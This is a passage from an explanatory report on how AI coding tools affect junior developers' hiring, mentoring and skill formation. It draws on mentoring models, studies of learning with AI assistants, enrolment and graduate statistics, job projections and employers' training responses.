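Here θ is higher when there are more exceptionally skilled experts. In Ide's illustration, N is 2.7, I is 1 and θ is 0.5, so each expert trains 1.7 novices and output grows by 30% per generation. When machines learn to do another 0.5 units of the work, each expert trains 1.2 novices and growth falls to 10%.

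Output still jumps by 68% when the automation arrives, because machines do the work better and the spare novices let less skilled experts start producing. Every novice has a job throughout, but the spare ones now learn from worse mentors. The gain shrinks to 41% after one generation and 19% after two, and disappears after three. After four generations, output is 16% lower than it would have been without the automation.

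Employers don't prevent this because the best experts already have more willing novices than they can take. If novices could pay extra for those places, they would, which would give the experts a reason to keep them.

The numbers are illustrative, and Ide describes two changes that would reverse the result. AI could create new work for novices, or it could let each expert run so many more projects that the best experts train more people in total. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits neither, but notes that nobody has yet tracked where the displaced juniors go. There are only anecdotal reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

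The model probably exaggerates the effect for software, since developers also learn from public code, documentation and their own mistakes, but mentors still matter. In Emanuel and colleagues' study, younger engineers who sat near their teammates later wrote better code and were more likely to be poached for better jobs. These findings support Ide's assumption about mentors and Becker's worry about rivals.

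Research on recessions also suggests that first jobs have lasting effects. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found that men who graduated from Canadian universities in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after about ten, as they moved from lower-paying employers to better ones. Today's graduates may recover more slowly, because recessions end and better employers start hiring again, while AI tools will keep improving.

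### Learning with an AI assistant

Juniors who do get hired now learn while using AI, which may change what they learn. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

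The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. That gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the higher score, though news reports often describe it as a 17% fall. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The difference was largest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant.

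Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
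| Began with questions and ended by delegating everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, as high as the average for the group without AI. This suggests that AI does little harm to people who use it to understand the work. But the groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may have asked better questions.

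The experiment also provides less evidence about beginners than its subject suggests. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years and only four had three years' experience or less. The quiz came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what people remembered later. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more than the chat assistant in the experiment did, because people using agents think less about what to ask.

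*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that two days after handing in their code, 12 of 29 students who had used AI couldn't recall a single line of it, compared with one of 26 who had worked without AI. Recalling code is not the same as being able to program, but the students who had used AI also did worse on the rest of the quiz.

Studies outside programming give mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews them, including a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. An ordinary GPT-4 tutor improved students' practice work by 48%, but they then scored 17% lower than other students in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice work by 127% and did not detectably lower exam scores. In another trial, students who had used an AI assistant did better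 on later tests without it. Fan concludes that no study yet shows whether AI is harming or improving skills across the population, because the trials are small and the large data sets on AI use don't measure what people have learned.

The closest thing to a large study in programming is Yao's *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which examines people who practise for programming contests. Yao reports that users who appeared to rely on AI improved less if it replaced their practice, but not if it supplemented it. This matches the pattern in Shen and Tamkin's recordings, though Yao inferred AI use from behaviour rather than observing it.

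### What working engineers have noticed

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Some worried that their skills were fading, and several described what Anthropic calls a paradox of supervision, in which checking Claude's work takes the coding skills that people may lose by relying on Claude. One engineer explained that fixing a hard bug by hand means reading a lot of code irrelevant to the bug, which teaches people how the system works. A senior engineer said they would worry more if they were early in their career.

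Mentoring had changed too. One employee sent 80% to 90% of their questions to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues asked for help less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. But if Ide's model is right, juniors who ask an AI may miss knowledge that their mentors have never written down.

Other engineers weren't worried. One accepted that their skills were fading but said they no longer needed them. Another objected that the fear of getting rusty assumes that coding will go back to how it was. These are opinions rather than measurements of skill, and they come from people who build the tool and whose answers weren't anonymous. About half said their collaboration with colleagues hadn't changed.

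### Fewer students, but a record number of graduates

Fewer US students are enrolling in computing in response to the weak job market. In spring 2026, enrolment in computer and information sciences was 8.4% lower than a year earlier at four-year institutions and 11.2% lower at two-year ones, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Clearinghouse Enrollment Insights* (2026). The Clearinghouse reports that computing enrolment was already declining in autumn 2025, although enrolment across all subjects grew by 1.0%.

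The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which covers departments that award doctorates, shows why employers haven't felt this yet:

| Bachelor's students | Change on previous year |
|---|---|
| New students, computer science | −12.9% |
| New students, all computing subjects | +1.2% |
| Total students, all computing subjects | −3.1% |
| Degrees awarded, all computing subjects | +11.9% |

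The number of degrees rose to 45,932 because the unusually large classes that entered four or five years earlier were graduating. More graduates are therefore competing for fewer junior jobs. The smaller classes that entered in 2025 will mostly graduate around 2029 and would have five years' experience around 2034.

The first two rows, which come from separate parts of the survey, also suggest that some students are choosing other computing subjects over computer science. The National Student Clearinghouse likewise finds students moving to applied, data-focused and health-related programmes. ABC News reports in *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) that more students want to learn some computing even as fewer major in it.

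AI isn't the only reason for the fall. KQED reports that changes to student visas reduced the number of international students, which affects master's programs most. But numbers have also fallen at colleges with mostly American undergraduates. MarketWatch (2026) reports that Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computer science majors in its final year and 34 in the year below.

Unemployment among recent computing graduates was high even before coding agents. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York put it at 6.1% in 2023 for computer science graduates aged 22 to 27, and 7.5% for computer engineering graduates. Yet only about one in six employed computer science graduates was doing work that doesn't usually require a degree, one of the lowest shares for any subject. Some of the unemployed may have been holding out for a good job, which graduates in other subjects had less reason to expect.

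### Official job projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics distinguishes software developers, who design software as well as build it, from computer programmers, who mainly write and test code to someone else's design. Its projections for 2024 to 2034, published in 2025, show the two occupations moving in opposite directions:

| Occupation | Jobs in 2024 | Projected change by 2034 |
|---|---|---|
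| Software developers | about 1.69 million | +16% |
| Computer programmers | about 121,000 | −6% |

Programmers, whose decline has made headlines, hold one job for every 14 held by software developers. The projected 16% rise in developer jobs over ten years is about 1.5% a year, slightly faster than the 1% a year that Crane and Soto measured for programming-heavy jobs after ChatGPT's release. The projections cover workers of all ages, so they can't show whether employers will fill the new jobs with beginners.

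### Will there be a shortage?

People who expect a shortage can point to the small cohorts of juniors since 2023 and the fall in enrolment. If demand for experienced developers grew by 16% over ten years, the industry in the first example would need 116 of them and have only 91. Rayo told Kellogg Insight that in the worst case, society would start to lose knowledge instead of accumulating it.

The opposite view is that AI will take over senior work too. At Anthropic, design and planning rose from 1% to 10% of Claude Code use between February and August 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. If AI soon did a fifth of the experienced developers' work, the industry in the example would need only 80 of them and wouldn't run short for about 18 years. That wouldn't help beginners, who would be training for jobs that were also disappearing.

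A third possibility is that cheaper software gives beginners new ways to enter the profession. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have been done otherwise. A small business that could never afford custom software might now hire one junior developer who works with an AI agent. So far there is little sign of enough demand for this, since many more new apps have appeared but total app use hasn't grown. A beginner who is the only developer at a small business would also have no experienced colleague to learn from, which is the problem Ide describes.

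Groups of juniors are already small, while the other two views depend on forecasts. But the size of any shortage depends just as much on AI's progress, and employers must decide how many people to train before they know how far AI will advance. If they train too few and AI stalls, correcting the mistake will take at least five years. If they train too many and AI takes over the work, employers lose the money they spent and the trainees lose several years.

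### What employers and governments are doing

Some employers are hiring more beginners. Shopify and Cloudflare have expanded their internships, and IBM announced in early 2026 that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States, though the increase is hard to judge without the starting number. According to McKinsey, Bank of America is keeping its intake steady, with nearly 4,000 summer interns and campus recruits in 2026, and has redesigned their jobs around AI.

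McKinsey also cites a March 2026 survey of about 1,500 executives and senior recruiters. Nearly three times as many expected AI to increase entry-level hiring that year as expected AI to reduce it. A third of employers also said that AI had already reduced the basic tasks that juniors learn from. The survey covers many industries and records expectations, so it doesn't contradict the payroll data on young workers in jobs exposed to AI.

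Other proposals would help employers cover the cost of training. Kellogg Insight describes public grants or loans for apprenticeships, and contracts under which trainees accept lower pay for a time after training. Garicano points to Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme, which refunds up to 90% of wage costs when companies provide certified training. In the earlier training example, a refund of about 63% of the junior's salary would cover the employer's yearly loss of $50,000. But governments would also pay for some training that companies would have provided anyway.

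Rayo and Garicano both want universities to produce graduates who can do more than AI alone. Rayo would teach broad principles that apply to many kinds of work, while Garicano would add practice in judging AI's output. Anthropic says it is supporting CodePath, an organisation that is adapting computer science courses to AI. AI companies have also added learning modes to their tools, which explain more and are meant to help users understand the work. The mathematics trial suggests that such modes can help, but junior developers can switch them off when they have a deadline.

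Few results are available from employers that have expanded junior hiring. They would need to show how quickly their recruits learn to work without close supervision, and how many stay long enough to repay the cost. The 2026 recruits have been at work for less than a year.
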